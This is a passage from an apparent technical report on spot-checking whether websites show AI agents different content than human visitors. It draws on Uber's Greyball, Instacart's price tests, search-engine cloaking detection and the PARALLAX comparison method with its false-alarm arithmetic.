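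The mystery shoppers had an easier job than most auditors. Vendors had no reason to look out for them, because the researchers never disclosed which vendors had sold the shoppers hake. When covert visits lead to penalties, offenders have a motive to identify the visitors.

### How Uber recognised inspectors

Uber had a motive to identify covert inspectors in Portland, Oregon, where it began operating in 2014 without the city's approval. City inspectors posed as passengers and ordered rides to catch its drivers. The New York Times revealed in 2017 that the company had been using a tool called Greyball to identify officials there and in other cities.

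Uber's staff drew a digital boundary around government offices and looked for people who often opened and closed the app there. They checked whether a user's credit card was linked to an institution such as a police credit union. Officials bought cheap phones to create new accounts, so staff visited local shops to find the device numbers of the cheapest models. People Uber marked as officials saw a false version of the app, with cars that didn't exist or no cars.

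Uber defended Greyball as protection against people who broke its terms of service, including competitors and people who meant to harm drivers. Within a week of the report, the company said it would stop using the tool against local regulators.

Most of these clues had nothing to do with how the inspectors behaved as passengers. A web auditor could imitate a shopper perfectly and still give itself away by using an address near its office, the cheapest supplier of home connections, or a browser with no history. The false app also shows that a normal-looking page doesn't prove a disguise has worked. Current and former employees revealed the deception, which supports offering rewards to insiders.

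### The same groceries at the same moment

A recent online test needed no disguise because real customers carried it out. Groundwork Collaborative's *Same Cart Different Price* (2025) describes how the think tank worked with Consumer Reports and the media organisation More Perfect Union to recruit 437 shoppers to investigate Instacart, an American grocery delivery service. The shoppers added the same items from the same store to their baskets at the same time, but did not buy them. In their presentation *Same Cart Different Price*, Gardner and Gedye (2026) explain that the investigators ran five of these sessions in September 2025 and compared screenshots.

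Almost three quarters of the items had more than one price. At one Seattle store, some shoppers saw a box of crackers for $3.99 and others for $4.89, according to 6abc's *Instacart responds to new report on grocery store price experiments* (2025). KRGV's *Instacart's AI-enabled pricing experiments may be inflating your grocery bill* reports that the price of a whole basket at a Safeway in the area ranged from about $114 to nearly $124.

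Instacart replied that these were not dynamic prices that changed in real time. According to CBS (2025), the company said ten retail partners were running the kind of tests that shops had long done in their physical stores. Fortune (2025) reported that Instacart ended the tests on 22 December, 13 days after the investigators published their findings. Retailers also lost access to the pricing software, according to BGR's *Instacart Ends AI Price Experiment After Consumer Reports Investigation*.

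Exposure can therefore change a large company's behaviour quickly, without a fine for the practice. But the company was under other pressure too. Consumer Reports' *Instacart Stops Pricing Tests on Its Platform Amid Outrage From Customers* notes that the decision followed several legislative and regulatory actions, including a proposed federal law against some kinds of individual pricing. Grocery prices also attract more press attention than the wording of a product description.

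Everyone shopped at the same time, so Instacart couldn't attribute the differences to price changes during the day. But the test didn't show why a particular shopper saw a particular price, because the shoppers weren't matched in pairs that differed in only one trait.

Such price tests would also make a spot check misleading. If a store shows $3.99 to half of its visitors and $4.89 to the other half, regardless of who they are, an agent and a person will see different prices in half of all comparisons. A checker with only one undeclared copy can't distinguish this from tailoring.

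### Applying this to spot checks

An auditor can adapt the sandwich test by fetching a page as an ordinary visitor, then as a declared agent, then as an ordinary visitor again. If the two ordinary copies match and the agent's copy differs, chance is a less likely explanation but still a possible one. Two visitors in the Seattle store would see the same price half the time, so the auditor needs follow-up comparisons.

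The right interval between fetches depends on how busy the page is. Ross reports that rental testers visited 1 to 6 hours apart, and testers of homes for sale 24 to 96 hours apart. Oh and Yinger explain that the two contacts should be close together, but not so close that the housing agent becomes suspicious. A page with 5,000 visits a day receives one about every 17 seconds, so two fetches within the same minute attract no attention. They would on a page with ten visits a day, so there the auditor could wait several hours and compare only the product description, which rarely changes, and not the price.

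Some visits look odd at any time of day. Ross warns that mortgage brokers who get most of their customers through referrals would notice a sudden increase in direct calls from strangers. Similarly, if real customers nearly always reach an obscure product page through a search or a category page, an auditor should avoid opening it directly.

The auditor should also rotate its undeclared visitors. *Fair Housing Testing* (Aranda and Sewell, 2015) describes how recent HUD studies capped the number of tests per person to limit how much one tester's manner could affect the results. The studies also excluded applicants who worked in the housing industry and kept the word "testing" out of recruitment material, because landlords who learned of the tests might have behaved better for a while or tried harder to spot the testers.

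For websites, the cap should apply to each combination of home connection and browser. It has to count fetches across all sites, because a bot-detection company that serves thousands of sites can see the same visitor on each. An auditor that makes 20,000 checks a day, each with two undeclared fetches, needs 800 home connections if no connection makes more than 50 fetches a day. When a penalty case forces the auditor to reveal the time of a visit, the auditor should retire the connection used for that visit.

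## What search engines learned from hidden crawls

Search engines faced a similar problem two decades before AI agents did. A cloaking site might show a crawler a page full of popular search terms but send people who clicked on the search result to a page of drug adverts. The closest precedent for undeclared spot checks is a programme that Microsoft began in 2007 for Live Search, which it renamed Bing in 2009.

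### Microsoft's unidentified visitor

Microsoft called its ordinary crawler MSNBot. In its 2006 post *Search robots in disguise*, the company told site owners that well-behaved bots identify themselves and that all Live Search requests used a name starting with MSNBot.

In the summer of 2007, site owners noticed visits that did not fit this description. Search Engine Roundtable's *Weird Referrals From Microsoft's Live Search?* (2007) quotes one owner who had received thousands of them. Each visitor seemed to have clicked on a Live Search result. But the search terms were single words typical of spam, many of them sexual, and had nothing to do with the page. When the owner opened the supposed list of results, it was empty.

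Microsoft ran a second bot that fetched pages without identifying itself, and compared those pages with the versions that MSNBot had received, according to Search Engine Land's *Microsoft Reports That Issues With Their Live Search Cloaking Detection System Have Been Fixed*. A blogger asked why Microsoft hadn't used the copies it already had. The company replied, in Search Engine People's *msnlive ponies up about the referrer spam*, that a stored copy would contain only what a spammer had shown MSNBot.

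The bot probably posed as a searcher because some spammers showed their real page to nobody else. *Detecting Stealth Web Pages That Use Click-Through Cloaking* (Wang and Ma, 2006), a Microsoft Research report, describes an address on a university website that returned three different pages. The crawler got text stuffed with search terms, a person who clicked on a search result got links for buying drugs, and anyone who opened the address directly, as an investigator might, got a fake error message. The server could tell the last two apart because browsers normally send the address of the page a visitor came from, which at that time included the search terms.

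A retailer could use the same trick on agents. If it showed its tailored sales text only to agents that followed a link from a price comparison site, a declared fetch that opened the address directly would never receive that text.

### Complaints, a warning and repeated repairs

The check caused trouble for honest sites, as Microsoft admitted in *Bing and cloaking detection* (2007). A bug made the bot download the adverts on each page, so advertising systems counted it as a person. This may have inflated the recorded number of advert views and lowered the recorded click rate. Some traffic software also counted the bot as a human visitor. The false search terms, which Microsoft had taken from one list for every site, made it harder for owners to see what had brought real visitors to their pages.

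In September 2007, a Microsoft representative gave the company's first public explanation of the visits. The representative called them a "quality check" and asked site owners not to block the addresses involved, warning that doing so "could prevent your site from being included" in the index. Search Engine Roundtable's *Microsoft Live Search's Strange Spam-Like Referrals Are Official Tests* (2007) reproduces the statement. Three months later, Microsoft told Search Engine Land that blocking the bot might, but would not necessarily, mark a site as spam.

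Such a warning makes sense because, without a penalty for refusing checks, a cloaking site can refuse every check it recognises. But many honest sites also block unfamiliar bots. One site owner, posting as incrediBILL, replied that blocking software had shut out that range of Microsoft addresses long before, because the visitor kept requesting pages and could not pass a test for humans. Chen and colleagues' tests with a headless browser suggest that such blocking is still common. An auditor should therefore retry from another connection after a refusal, and should not count the refusal as evidence of tailoring.

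In December 2007 Microsoft said that the bot no longer requested adverts from the Google and Overture advertising networks, and that its search terms now suited each site. It also promised far fewer visits and opened a forum for questions.

The repairs did not last. In December 2008 a site owner reported that the visits were triggering adverts again. Microsoft switched the feature off in April 2009, according to MediaPost's *Live Search Cloaking Crawler Turned Off* (2009). Soon afterwards it wrote in *Live Search is listening* that it had modified the cloaking detector after complaints of excessive crawling. In August another owner counted more than 150 visits from supposed searchers for the word "donate". Search Engine Roundtable's *Did Microsoft Finally Fix The Fake Referrer Spam Issue?* (2009) reports that Microsoft announced a fix that month, then apologised because the visits had continued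 and announced another. Many site owners assumed the August visits were cloaking checks, but Microsoft did not confirm this.

Much of the damage came from the number of visits. One person who commented on Search Engine People's article said the bot made up over 30% of their site's traffic. Random checks at the rates calculated earlier would add very little traffic. If an auditor checks a site with 5,000 visits a day on 2% of days, making three undeclared fetches each time, that adds three visits to every 250,000. The auditor should still avoid loading adverts, because advertisers may pay for each view. Many people use advert blockers, so skipping the adverts wouldn't necessarily reveal the check.

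A less obvious flaw would have weakened any deterrent effect. Microsoft told Search Engine Land that the bot would stop visiting sites not found to be cloaking, but might keep visiting those that were. An owner who knew this could watch the server logs until the visits stopped, then start cloaking. To prevent this, an auditor has to keep checking sites at the same rate after they pass.

### What Google has said about its own checks

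Search marketers often assume that Google also crawls without identifying itself to catch cloaking. Google's public statements are consistent with this but don't confirm it.

Matt Cutts, who led Google's work against web spam, explained in *Other Google fetching* that Googlebot, the company's main crawler, makes only some of the requests that come from Google's addresses. Several other systems fetch pages from a separate range of addresses, mostly when a person requests one, and Google's employees also browse the web from company addresses. When a reader asked how his own browser identified itself, Cutts replied that it usually had "a normal user-agent". A site owner could still look up these addresses and find that they belonged to Google.

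Cutts also described a manual check. WebmasterWorld, a forum for site owners, had let Googlebot read pages that other visitors could see only after registering. In *A quick word about cloaking*, Cutts says he searched for a phrase, clicked on the forum's page in the results, and got the same page as Googlebot, because the forum's administrator had apparently changed the code. Search Engine Land reports Cutts as saying that Google checks for cloaking both by algorithm and manually, but gives no details of the automatic checks.

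*Inside Googlebot* (Google, March 2026) explains that Googlebot is one of dozens of clients that share a central crawling system. Each client sets its own User-Agent string, and Google publicly documents only the larger ones. In a podcast that month, Google's Gary Illyes said that "dozens, if not hundreds" of crawlers would need documenting, and that Google leaves out the small ones for lack of space on the page. Search Engine Journal quotes his remarks in *Google Says Hundreds Of Their Crawlers Are Not Documented*. Neither Google's post nor the quoted remarks mention cloaking. An undocumented crawler could equally be a disguised check or a small internal project.

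The best first-hand evidence that Google's staff have compared pages this way is *Cloak of Visibility* (2016), a research paper by Invernizzi, Thomas and colleagues. The researchers, all but one of whom worked at Google, fetched each page in 11 guises. Some claimed to be Googlebot and used Google's network, while others were ordinary browsers on home and mobile connections. But the researchers wrote only that they assumed Google had some defences against cloaking, so the paper doesn't show what the company does routinely.

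### Where cloaking concentrated and how long it lasted

In *Improving Cloaking Detection Using Search Query Popularity and Monetizability* (2006), Microsoft researchers Kumar Chellapilla and David Chickering tested whether cloaking was more common in results for lucrative searches. They took the 5,000 most popular searches on Microsoft's search engine and the 5,000 that earned it the most from adverts, then collected the top 200 results for each search from Google, Ask.com and Microsoft's engine. Their software fetched every page once as MSNBot and once as Internet Explorer. If the text differed, it fetched both versions again to separate cloaking from ordinary changes.

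They estimated that 6.0% of the results for popular searches were cloaking spam, compared with 9.7% for lucrative ones. Results for the most affected 2% of searches were on average ten times as likely to be cloaked as the rest. If every search returns the same number of results, that 2% contains about 17% of all the cloaked pages, so checking only those searches would find more than eight times as many cloaked pages as spreading the same number of checks evenly. But the researchers could identify those searches only because they had checked all 10,000, which is another reason for an auditor to keep a random sample.

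These figures are probably too low. The two versions of each request differed in the User-Agent string, so a site that recognised MSNBot by its IP address alone could have gone undetected.

Invernizzi and colleagues used a wider range of disguises ten years later. They checked 135,577 addresses from Google's search results and adverts, chosen with terms that attract fraud. The table puts their results beside the earlier ones:

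| Study | Pages checked | Share that cloaked |
|---|---|---|
| Chellapilla and Chickering, 2006 | Results for popular searches | 6.0% |
| Chellapilla and Chickering, 2006 | Results for lucrative searches | 9.7% |
| Invernizzi and colleagues, 2016 | Top 100 results for luxury goods | 11.7% |
| Invernizzi and colleagues, 2016 | Adverts for health products and mobile software | 4.9% |

In tests on pages of known type, the 2016 software wrongly flagged 0.9% of honest pages and missed 18% of cloaked ones. If its error rates were the same on the new pages, the two kinds of error nearly cancelled out for the adverts, and the true figure for luxury goods was about 13%. These numbers don't describe the web as a whole, and the rows don't form a trend, because the two studies used different search terms and methods.

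How long cloaked pages survived matters as much as how many there were. In *Cloak and Dagger*, Wang, Savage and Voelker (2011) tracked popular and pharmaceutical search terms for more than five months and found that cloakers could expect to keep their pages in search results for several days. That is long enough to make a disposable site profitable. In five days, the throwaway domain in the earlier example would earn enough to pay for 20 replacements.

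### What gives a check away

Site owners recognised the Live Search bot from their own logs. In the 2008 forum thread *Odd search referrals from Live*, an owner posting as robzilla reported that the visits came from a narrow range of addresses and always used the same browser name. Robzilla also reported that the bot loaded the page and its style sheet but no images, never opened a second page, and almost always arrived shortly after MSNBot had fetched the same page. incrediBILL had pointed out a year earlier that anyone who could spot the bot this easily could also cloak against it.

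Spammers didn't have to study their own logs, because they could buy lists of addresses. Invernizzi and colleagues obtained ten cloaking programs, priced from $167 to $13,188. Three of them used the same subscription list, which held 54,166 addresses of search engines and other crawlers. It cost $350 a year and was updated twice a day. Subscribers could have their software report every visitor to a central server, which helped the service find new crawlers. A separate list covered more than 50 million addresses, including those of 30 security companies and several universities.

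A shared list threatens spot checks in the same way that a bot-detection company serving thousands of sites does. But the subscription service never identified the researchers' connections, even though the researchers had visited sites that used it. They suggest that they may have crawled too little to attract attention, or that the service may not have worked very well.

If one site in a hundred reported its visitors to such a service, a home connection that made 50 fetches a day would appear in the reports three or four times a week. An ordinary household might appear as often, but it would not keep appearing moments after a declared agent had opened the same page. The service could search its reports for that pattern.

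Waiting longer between the two fetches hides the link, but it gives the page more time to change. Invernizzi and colleagues set no time limit on their fetches, and pages that had changed in between were one of the main causes of their false alarms. Suppose that the relevant text on an average page changes once every ten days for ordinary reasons, and that an auditor makes 20,000 checks a day:

| Gap between the two fetches | Innocent differences per day |
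|---|---|
| One minute | About 1 |
| One hour | About 80 |
| One day | About 1,900 |

An hour is workable if software can filter out most of the 80 differences, which comparison methods have to do anyway. A day is too long for most pages. The auditor can also vary the order of the two fetches, so that the undeclared visitor sometimes comes first.

The search engines' difficulties are a slightly pessimistic guide here, because a spammer who was unsure about a visitor could show the harmless page and lose at most one customer. The undeclared visit then failed, because it had to see the scam to prove anything. But when a retailer tailors pages for agents, the undeclared fetch is meant to collect the harmless page that customers normally see, so the retailer can defeat it only by risking that customers see the sales text meant for agents.

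The retailer may be safer watching for suspicious declared requests and leaving the sales text out of its responses to them. An agent's vendor can prevent this by pairing each undeclared fetch with a declared visit that its agents make anyway to answer a real question, instead of sending a declared request just for the check.

### Checks run in volunteers' browsers

Invernizzi and colleagues expected crawlers' disguises to become more expensive as cloakers improved, and proposed that real visitors supply the second copy of a page for comparison. *Cloaker Catcher* (Duan, Wang and Lee, 2017) presented a client-based detection system of this kind.

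In the first of two designs that Invernizzi's team outlined, the search engine adds a short digest to each link, made from its crawler's copy of the page. When someone clicks, the browser compares the digest with the page that arrives and warns the person if they differ too much. Most comparisons never leave the person's computer, which protects privacy. But a news page that has changed since the crawler's visit may trigger a false warning, and people who see too many false warnings will ignore them.

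In the other design, the browser anonymously sends the search engine a digest of the page the person received. If the digest doesn't match the crawler's copy, the search engine immediately fetches the page again to rule out an ordinary update. This solves the problem of old copies, but the digest must not leak personal details from the page, and a dishonest participant could send false digests to get a competitor's page removed. The researchers suggest limiting the number of reports and relying on the majority, but they concede that pages with few visitors may remain a problem.

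An agent's vendor could adapt either design by using its agent's copy of a page in place of the crawler's. It would not need many shoppers who sometimes open the page behind an answer. Suppose 1% of shoppers do so, and 1% of those have agreed to take part. A retailer with 5,000 agent visits a day would face a comparison every two days on average, 25 times as often as the 2% rate requires. A small shop with ten agent visits a day would face one every 1,000 days, half the 0.2% rate calculated for such a shop. The vendor could therefore rely on volunteers for large sites but would need undeclared fetches for small ones.

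A volunteer's report is also weak evidence on its own. A digest shows that two copies differ but not how, and sending the vendor's agent back to the page can't confirm what the volunteer saw. It would be sensible to use these reports to choose where to send undeclared fetches, and to base any accusation on full copies that the auditor collected. If a site passes every undeclared fetch but unrelated volunteers keep reporting differences, the site can probably detect the fetches.

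### Whether hidden crawls deterred anyone

When Search Engine Land asked whether the Live Search tool had helped, Microsoft replied that it had "measured a significant decrease in the amount of spam" since that autumn's update, but gave no figures. The update included several other anti-spam tools, so the decrease may have had little to do with the hidden bot.

Even a precise figure would not have been evidence of deterrence, because removing cloaked pages reduces spam in search results even if spammers cloak as much as before. To measure deterrence, Microsoft would have had to count how many sites tried to cloak, including those it had already removed.

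Research suggests that cloakers felt little pressure. In *Juice*, Wang, Savage and Voelker infiltrated a network that used hijacked websites and cloaking to lead searchers to scams such as fake anti-virus software. The network was small and changed little, which the researchers took as a sign that it had few opponents to adapt to. Invernizzi and colleagues took apart cloaking programs and found that they relied on much simpler clues than researchers already knew how to use. They thought developers had no reason to improve programs that still worked.

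But most of these cloakers, like the owners of throwaway domains, had too little to lose for any rate of checks to deter them. When a search engine removes a hijacked site, the scammer using it loses only that site, and its rightful owner suffers most of the harm. The cloakers' persistence is therefore weak evidence of how an established retailer would behave.

Two observations hint that cloakers with more to lose behave differently. First, cloaking was less than half as common in Google's adverts as in its search results. Invernizzi and colleagues think this is probably because adverts cost money. An advertiser who gets caught may lose that money, whereas a place in the search results is free. But the adverts and the search results came from different trades, which could also explain the gap. Second, WebmasterWorld, an established site, changed its pages after a blogger publicly accused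 it of cloaking, though it was responding to exposure rather than the threat of a hidden crawl.

Neither Google nor Microsoft appears to have announced a rate of hidden checks and kept to it, so the theory that an announced rate deters has not had a fair test on the web. An agent's vendor could test it by randomly dividing similar sites into two groups, announcing frequent checks to only one group, and later making one comparison on every site in both. If 2% of the unwarned sites tailored their pages, the warning halved that share, and each comparison detected tailoring half the time, the vendor would need about 4,700 sites in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the warning's effect. At 20,000 checks a day, the comparisons would take half a day.

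## Comparing the two copies without accusing honest sites

A page can change between two visits a minute apart because its adverts rotate, its headlines update or the site is testing a new layout. An auditor who mistakes this churn for tailoring will accuse honest sites. Using a simple comparison of the text, Chen and colleagues found differences on 7.2% of popular sites even when both requests came from the same browser. When one request carried the name of an AI company's bot, the figure was 7.7% to 8.9%, so churn could account for most of those differences.

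PARALLAX, a procedure developed to address this problem, raised false alarms on only 0.9% of sites. It is a good model for the comparison in a spot check. But if very few sites tailor their pages, even that error rate produces more false accusations than true ones.

### Why one copy from each side is too few

Wu and Davison, in *Detecting Semantic Cloaking on the Web*, give the example of a college homepage that shows a different staff member on every visit. If a crawler's copy shows one professor and a browser's copy shows another, you can't tell from these two copies whether the server chose by visitor or at random. A second browser copy helps because it will probably show a third professor.

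Their software looked for cloaking aimed at search engines, and they checked its decisions on 400 pages by hand. With two copies from each side, 91.5% of the pages it labelled deceptive were deceptive, compared with 77% with one copy from each side. The one-copy version found more of the deceptive pages, 90% against 83%, but the researchers thought a search engine would rather miss some pages than mislabel honest ones. An auditor that can penalise sites should take the same view, since it can catch a tailoring retailer at the next check but can't easily repair an honest one's reputation.

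To save requests, Wu and Davison first fetched each page once as a crawler and once as a browser. They fetched more copies only if the crawler's copy contained more than three words that the browser's copy lacked, which was true of 8.3% of 4.4 million pages. An auditor of agents' pages could do the same, but it should also look for words missing from the agent's copy. Otherwise it would miss a retailer that hides a safety recall from agents.

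More copies don't help if the auditor's own software causes the difference. In *How Time Serves Ads to AI Agents*, Lane (2026) requested TIME's pages under the names of various bots using curl, a common command-line program. The server refused GPTBot, ChatGPT-User and Claude-User, and Lane worked out a plausible business reason for the refusals. But when Lane sent the same names from a Python program, the server returned pages with adverts for all three. Changing the headers made no difference, so the likely cause was the way each program opens an encrypted connection. The error that Schmalbach received as ChatGPT-User may have had the same cause. Lane recommends repeating every test with a second, unrelated program.

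### Measuring how much a page changes by itself

PARALLAX sends 18 requests for each page over one to two minutes. The first, the last and one at a random position in between identify the client as Chrome. The other 15 use other names, including ChatGPT-User, Googlebot, Firefox and an invented research bot, and are sent in random order. All 18 come from the same program, which imitates Chrome's way of opening a connection. They differ only in the User-Agent string, except that one client also asks for Markdown.

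The software reduces each response to its main text, so that formatting changes don't count, and splits the text into overlapping runs of five words. The dissimilarity of two copies is the share of their distinct runs that appear in only one of them. For example, "This vacuum cleaner suits small flats and houses" contains four runs. If another copy ends in "offices" instead of "houses", the copies share three runs and each has one of its own. Two of the five distinct runs are unshared, so the dissimilarity is 0.4.

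Let B1 and B2 be the first and last browser copies, A the agent's copy, and d the dissimilarity. The displacement of the agent's copy is

min(d(A, B1), d(A, B2)) − d(B1, B2)

In words, it is the distance from the agent's copy to whichever browser copy it resembles more, minus the distance between the two browser copies. Two invented pages show the effect:

| | Product page | News front page |
|---|---|---|
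| First browser copy against last, d(B1, B2) | 0.02 | 0.30 |
| Agent's copy against first browser copy | 0.15 | 0.28 |
| Agent's copy against last browser copy | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| Displacement | 0.14 − 0.02 = 0.12 | 0.17 − 0.30 = −0.13 |

The news page differed more between the two browser visits than between the first browser copy and the agent's copy, so its displacement is negative. The product page hardly changed between browser visits, and its displacement is well above the 0.05 at which PARALLAX flags a page. Comparing the agent's copy with only the first browser copy would have made the news page look more suspicious than the product page.

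A sentence or two of sales text on a long page barely affects the displacement, so PARALLAX also measures a quantity called the excess. It counts the words in sentences that appear only in the agent's copy, then subtracts the average number of words that one browser copy has and the other lacks. If the agent's copy contains a new 25-word recommendation, and each browser copy has a 6-word line that the other lacks, the excess is 25 − 6 = 19 words. The threshold was 8 words for steady pages and up to 16 for changeable ones, so PARALLAX would flag this page either way.

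Displacement alone found only 25% of the planted changes. The excess alone found 89%, but missed every case in which text had disappeared.

### A browser fetch as the control

The software scores the copy from the third Chrome request as if an agent had received it. If a site treats agents and browsers alike, this control copy is as likely to get a high score as the agent's copy, so the share of sites flagged for the control copy estimates how often the method flags an agent's copy by mistake.

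The control has to come at a random position. If it always came right after the first Chrome request, the page would have less time to change before the control than before most of the agents' requests, and the method would look more reliable than it is.

Chen and colleagues set the thresholds so that the control would trigger a flag on at most 1% of sites. They chose them using one half of the sites and applied them to the other half, because thresholds tend to perform best on the data used to choose them. The control triggered flags on 0.9% of sites. Requests sent as Firefox, which sites have little reason to treat differently from Chrome, triggered flags on 1.3%.

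To test how often PARALLAX misses tailored pages, the researchers built 1,480 test pages from 40 real articles. Most of these pages changed only for AI bots, with paragraphs deleted, text replaced, or text added and sometimes hidden from view. PARALLAX found 97% of the changes and flagged none of the unmodified pages. But the test pages imitated routine updates with only a rotating headline and a timestamp, so the method may well miss more on a busy shop's site.

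### Results on 4,705 sites

In October 2026 the researchers applied PARALLAX to the 10,000 most popular web domains. After they removed domains that served no ordinary page and merged those belonging to the same site, 4,705 sites gave usable results from a university network. The table shows how these sites treated some of the identities:

| Declared identity | Sites that refused it | Sites that altered content |
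|---|---|---|
| Chrome (the control) | 0.2% | 0.9% |
| Firefox | 0.5% | 1.3% |
| Invented research bot | 5.7% | 2.9% |
| Claude-User | 17.7% | 3.2% |
| Perplexity-User | 20.3% | 3.4% |
| ChatGPT-User | 21.2% | 4.6% |
| Googlebot | 21.6% | 5.3% |

Most of the altered content had nothing to do with AI. Many sites send a shorter or simpler page to any visitor that isn't a browser, so even an unknown research bot received altered content on 2.9% of sites. Using an AI agent's name increased that rate by between 0.3 percentage points, for Claude-User, and 1.7 points, for ChatGPT-User.

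Text written for AI systems was rarer still. A language model sorted the passages that only agents had received and flagged 177 sites, mostly because of block notices and sign-in prompts. The researchers then read the suspicious passages and every other agent-only passage that mentioned AI, agents or sponsorship, which left four sites. Two served documentation written for coding agents, and a third added an introduction for AI readers to its documentation. The fourth, a news publisher that was evidently TIME, showed agents sponsored text that it withheld from both browsers and Googlebot.

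Lane found that when a TIME page carried an advert, the advert came before the article and made up 41% to 70% of the text file sent to the bot.

All these requests came from researchers using the bots' names, which probably explains most refusals. In the test with Anthropic's real fetcher, the fetcher received 77% of the pages that sites had refused to the researchers. Sites blocked it on only 2%, and on another 14% the fetcher itself declined to fetch the page, for instance because the site's published rules for bots forbade it. It also received 95% of 60 pages that the researchers had been able to fetch.

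But this test recorded only whether a page arrived, not whether its text matched a browser's copy, so it doesn't show how often sites tailor pages only for verified fetchers. A vendor could find out by comparing the copies its real agent receives with a browser's, as Chen and colleagues advise.

### When very few sites tailor their pages

Four sites in 4,705 is about nine in 10,000. Suppose that ten of 10,000 sites tailor their pages and an auditor checks each site once with PARALLAX. PARALLAX would flag 97% of the ten, or about 10 sites, and 0.9% of the 9,990 honest sites, or about 90. Only about one flag in ten would be correct.

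Other methods give different results for the same 10,000 sites:

| Method | Tailoring sites flagged | Honest sites flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any difference in the text | 10 | 719 | 1% |
| PARALLAX | 9.7 | 90 | 10% |
| PARALLAX with stricter thresholds | 7.0 | 40 | 15% |
| Detector by Duan and colleagues | 9.7 | 30 | 24% |
| PARALLAX, then a second fetch days later | 8.7 | 11 | 44% |

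The stricter thresholds cut false alarms to 0.4% of sites, but also cut the share of planted changes found from 97% to 70%. The detector by Duan and colleagues learns how each site's text and layout normally vary, and flags copies that don't fit the pattern. It found 97.1% of cloaking, with false alarms on 0.3% of honest cases. This method suits large retailers that an auditor checks often, but for a small shop the auditor would first have to collect enough copies to learn the pattern. The detector's figures come from search-engine cloaking and may not hold for subtler text aimed at agents.

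The problem nearly disappears where violations are common. In the luxury-goods search results that Invernizzi and colleagues studied, about 13% of pages probably cloaked. At a false alarm rate of 0.9%, the same as PARALLAX's, about 93% of their software's flags would have been correct. An auditor can therefore trust a flag more on a site it already had reason to suspect, such as one reported by volunteers, than on a site checked at random.

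### Fetching the page again

False alarms recur much less often than real alterations when flagged pages are fetched again. When Chen and colleagues did this, 90% of the real alterations were still there, but only 5 of the 41 pages that had triggered a flag for the Chrome control did so again. If the same proportions hold for the ten tailoring sites and the 90 false alarms, 8.7 true flags and 11 false ones remain, so the share of correct flags rises from 10% to 44%.

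Because 41 is a small sample, the 5 recurrences are consistent with a true recurrence rate for false alarms of anywhere from 5% to 26%, which puts the share of correct flags between about 65% and 28%. Anywhere in that range, one repeat justifies a closer look but not a penalty.

On the scale of a full programme, false alarms become a serious burden. Checking each of a million honest sites on 2% of days means 7.3 checks per site a year, or 7.3 million in all. At a false alarm rate of 0.9%, they produce about 66,000 false flags, of which some 8,000 survive one repeat. (The 0.9% counts a site if any of up to three pages triggers a flag, so a check that loads only one page would probably produce fewer.)

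This calculation assumes that errors are independent, so a false alarm on one day doesn't change the chance of another the next day. If so, five repeats would leave only about two false flags a year, but would also lose 41% of the true flags. But some errors have lasting causes. A shop that spends a month testing two product descriptions on its visitors could fail several repeats by chance, although a shop with no such test would almost never fail one.

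To get around this, the auditor could follow up each flag by fetching the page 16 times in random order, eight times as a declared agent and eight as an ordinary visitor, and checking each copy for the passage that triggered the flag. If the declaration doesn't affect what the site serves, all 12,870 ways of choosing which eight visits were declared are equally likely, so the chance that the passage appears in all eight declared copies and no others is at most 1 in 12,870. This test would reduce the 66,000 false flags to about five a year.

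The auditor has to choose the passage before the test begins, because with 16 copies of a busy page some phrase may fit the pattern by chance. It should also start each visit without stored cookies and spread the declared and undeclared visits over several connections. Otherwise, a shop that is testing different product descriptions and assigns them by connection could show one version to all the declared visits. A site that tailors only some visits would not produce the perfect pattern, so the auditor would need more fetches and a less strict rule to detect it.

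A flag may be correct even if it doesn't recur. According to Digiday, TIME can schedule its adverts for agents by date, so a campaign may end between the first check and the repeat. When a passage has disappeared, the auditor should keep the copies and check the site again sooner than usual, particularly around events that attract many agents. For example, TIME's bot traffic peaks when the magazine publishes one of its lists.

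### Deciding what a real difference means

Repeated fetches can prove that a site treats agents differently, but not that it misleads anyone. In Chen and colleagues' sweep, about 216 sites served different content to ChatGPT-User. Routine page changes between fetches would explain roughly 42 of them, and most of the rest differed for harmless technical reasons that would appear again in every repeated fetch.

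Wu and Davison found similar cases when they checked about 1,000 cloaked pages by hand. Some servers gave browsers links containing a code to track the visitor, and left the code out for crawlers. Others omitted advertising links from the crawler's copy, which helped search engines because a paid link is weak evidence of a page's quality.

Differences that an unknown bot also receives are better ranked near the bottom of the reviewers' list than discarded by software. In these cases the site is not reacting to AI names, and many of them are harmless. But discarding them all would also miss a retailer that shows its sales text to everything except browsers.

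Hand review in the PARALLAX study showed that nearly all of the 177 sites the language model had marked were irrelevant. A list of phrases typical of text aimed at AI missed three of the four sites that mattered. The model was small, with 7 billion parameters, and a current one would probably make far fewer mistakes, but a person should still read the passages to confirm any finding that could lead to a penalty.

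Online shops will need more of this work than most sites. In the sweep, 7.5% of them altered content for AI bots, compared with 0.9% of government sites.

Reviewers could start with differences that change what a shopper is told. Chen and colleagues had six language models summarise flagged pages and answer a question about what each site offered, once from the bot's copy and once from a browser's. Another model judged whether the user would get materially different information. The share of pages with such a difference was 61 to 78 percentage points higher for missing text than for churn, and 31 to 60 points higher for replaced text. The churn rate had to be subtracted because even two browser copies of the same page gave materially different answers up to 25% of the time.

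Even a real and harmful difference between the two copies may not be the site's fault. Invernizzi and colleagues found popular sites that carried cloaked adverts, probably without their owners' knowledge. If a retailer's page shows agents a false claim, the auditor should trace the claim to its source before naming the retailer, because it may have come through an advertising network.

Wu and Davison couldn't classify some pages even by hand, and suggested a separate category for them. A checking programme needs one too, because reviewers who must choose between "honest" and "tailoring" will accuse some sites they are unsure about.

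### What the comparison can miss

Besides changes inside images, PARALLAX can miss a changed price in the text if nothing else on the page differs. On a 1,000-word page, one different number affects at most five runs of words, which gives a dissimilarity of about 0.01, and a line such as "Price: 199 dollars" is too short to reach the 8-word threshold. An auditor should therefore extract prices, stock levels and safety notices and compare them separately.

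The method is weakest at detecting omissions. It found only 42% of the smallest deletions in the test pages, which removed about a tenth of the text. A missing safety recall could be a single sentence, which may be an even smaller share of a page.

Screenshots would catch some of the changes that text comparison misses. When Invernizzi and colleagues removed one type of comparison at a time from their software, it missed more cloaked pages without screenshots than without any other type. But pages that had not finished loading caused false alarms, as did a security company's "checking your browser" notice that appeared on only some fetches. An auditor that adds screenshots therefore has to measure the false alarm rate again.

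The two copies also have to come from the same kind of program. Many pages are nearly empty until a browser runs their scripts, and the major AI companies' crawlers generally don't run them. Chen and colleagues found that a page's text differed before and after its scripts ran, whatever name their program declared, so they only compared copies taken at the same stage. A vendor that compared its fetcher's copy with one from a volunteer's browser would see many differences that tailoring didn't cause. It could avoid this by also fetching the page undeclared with the same software its agent uses.

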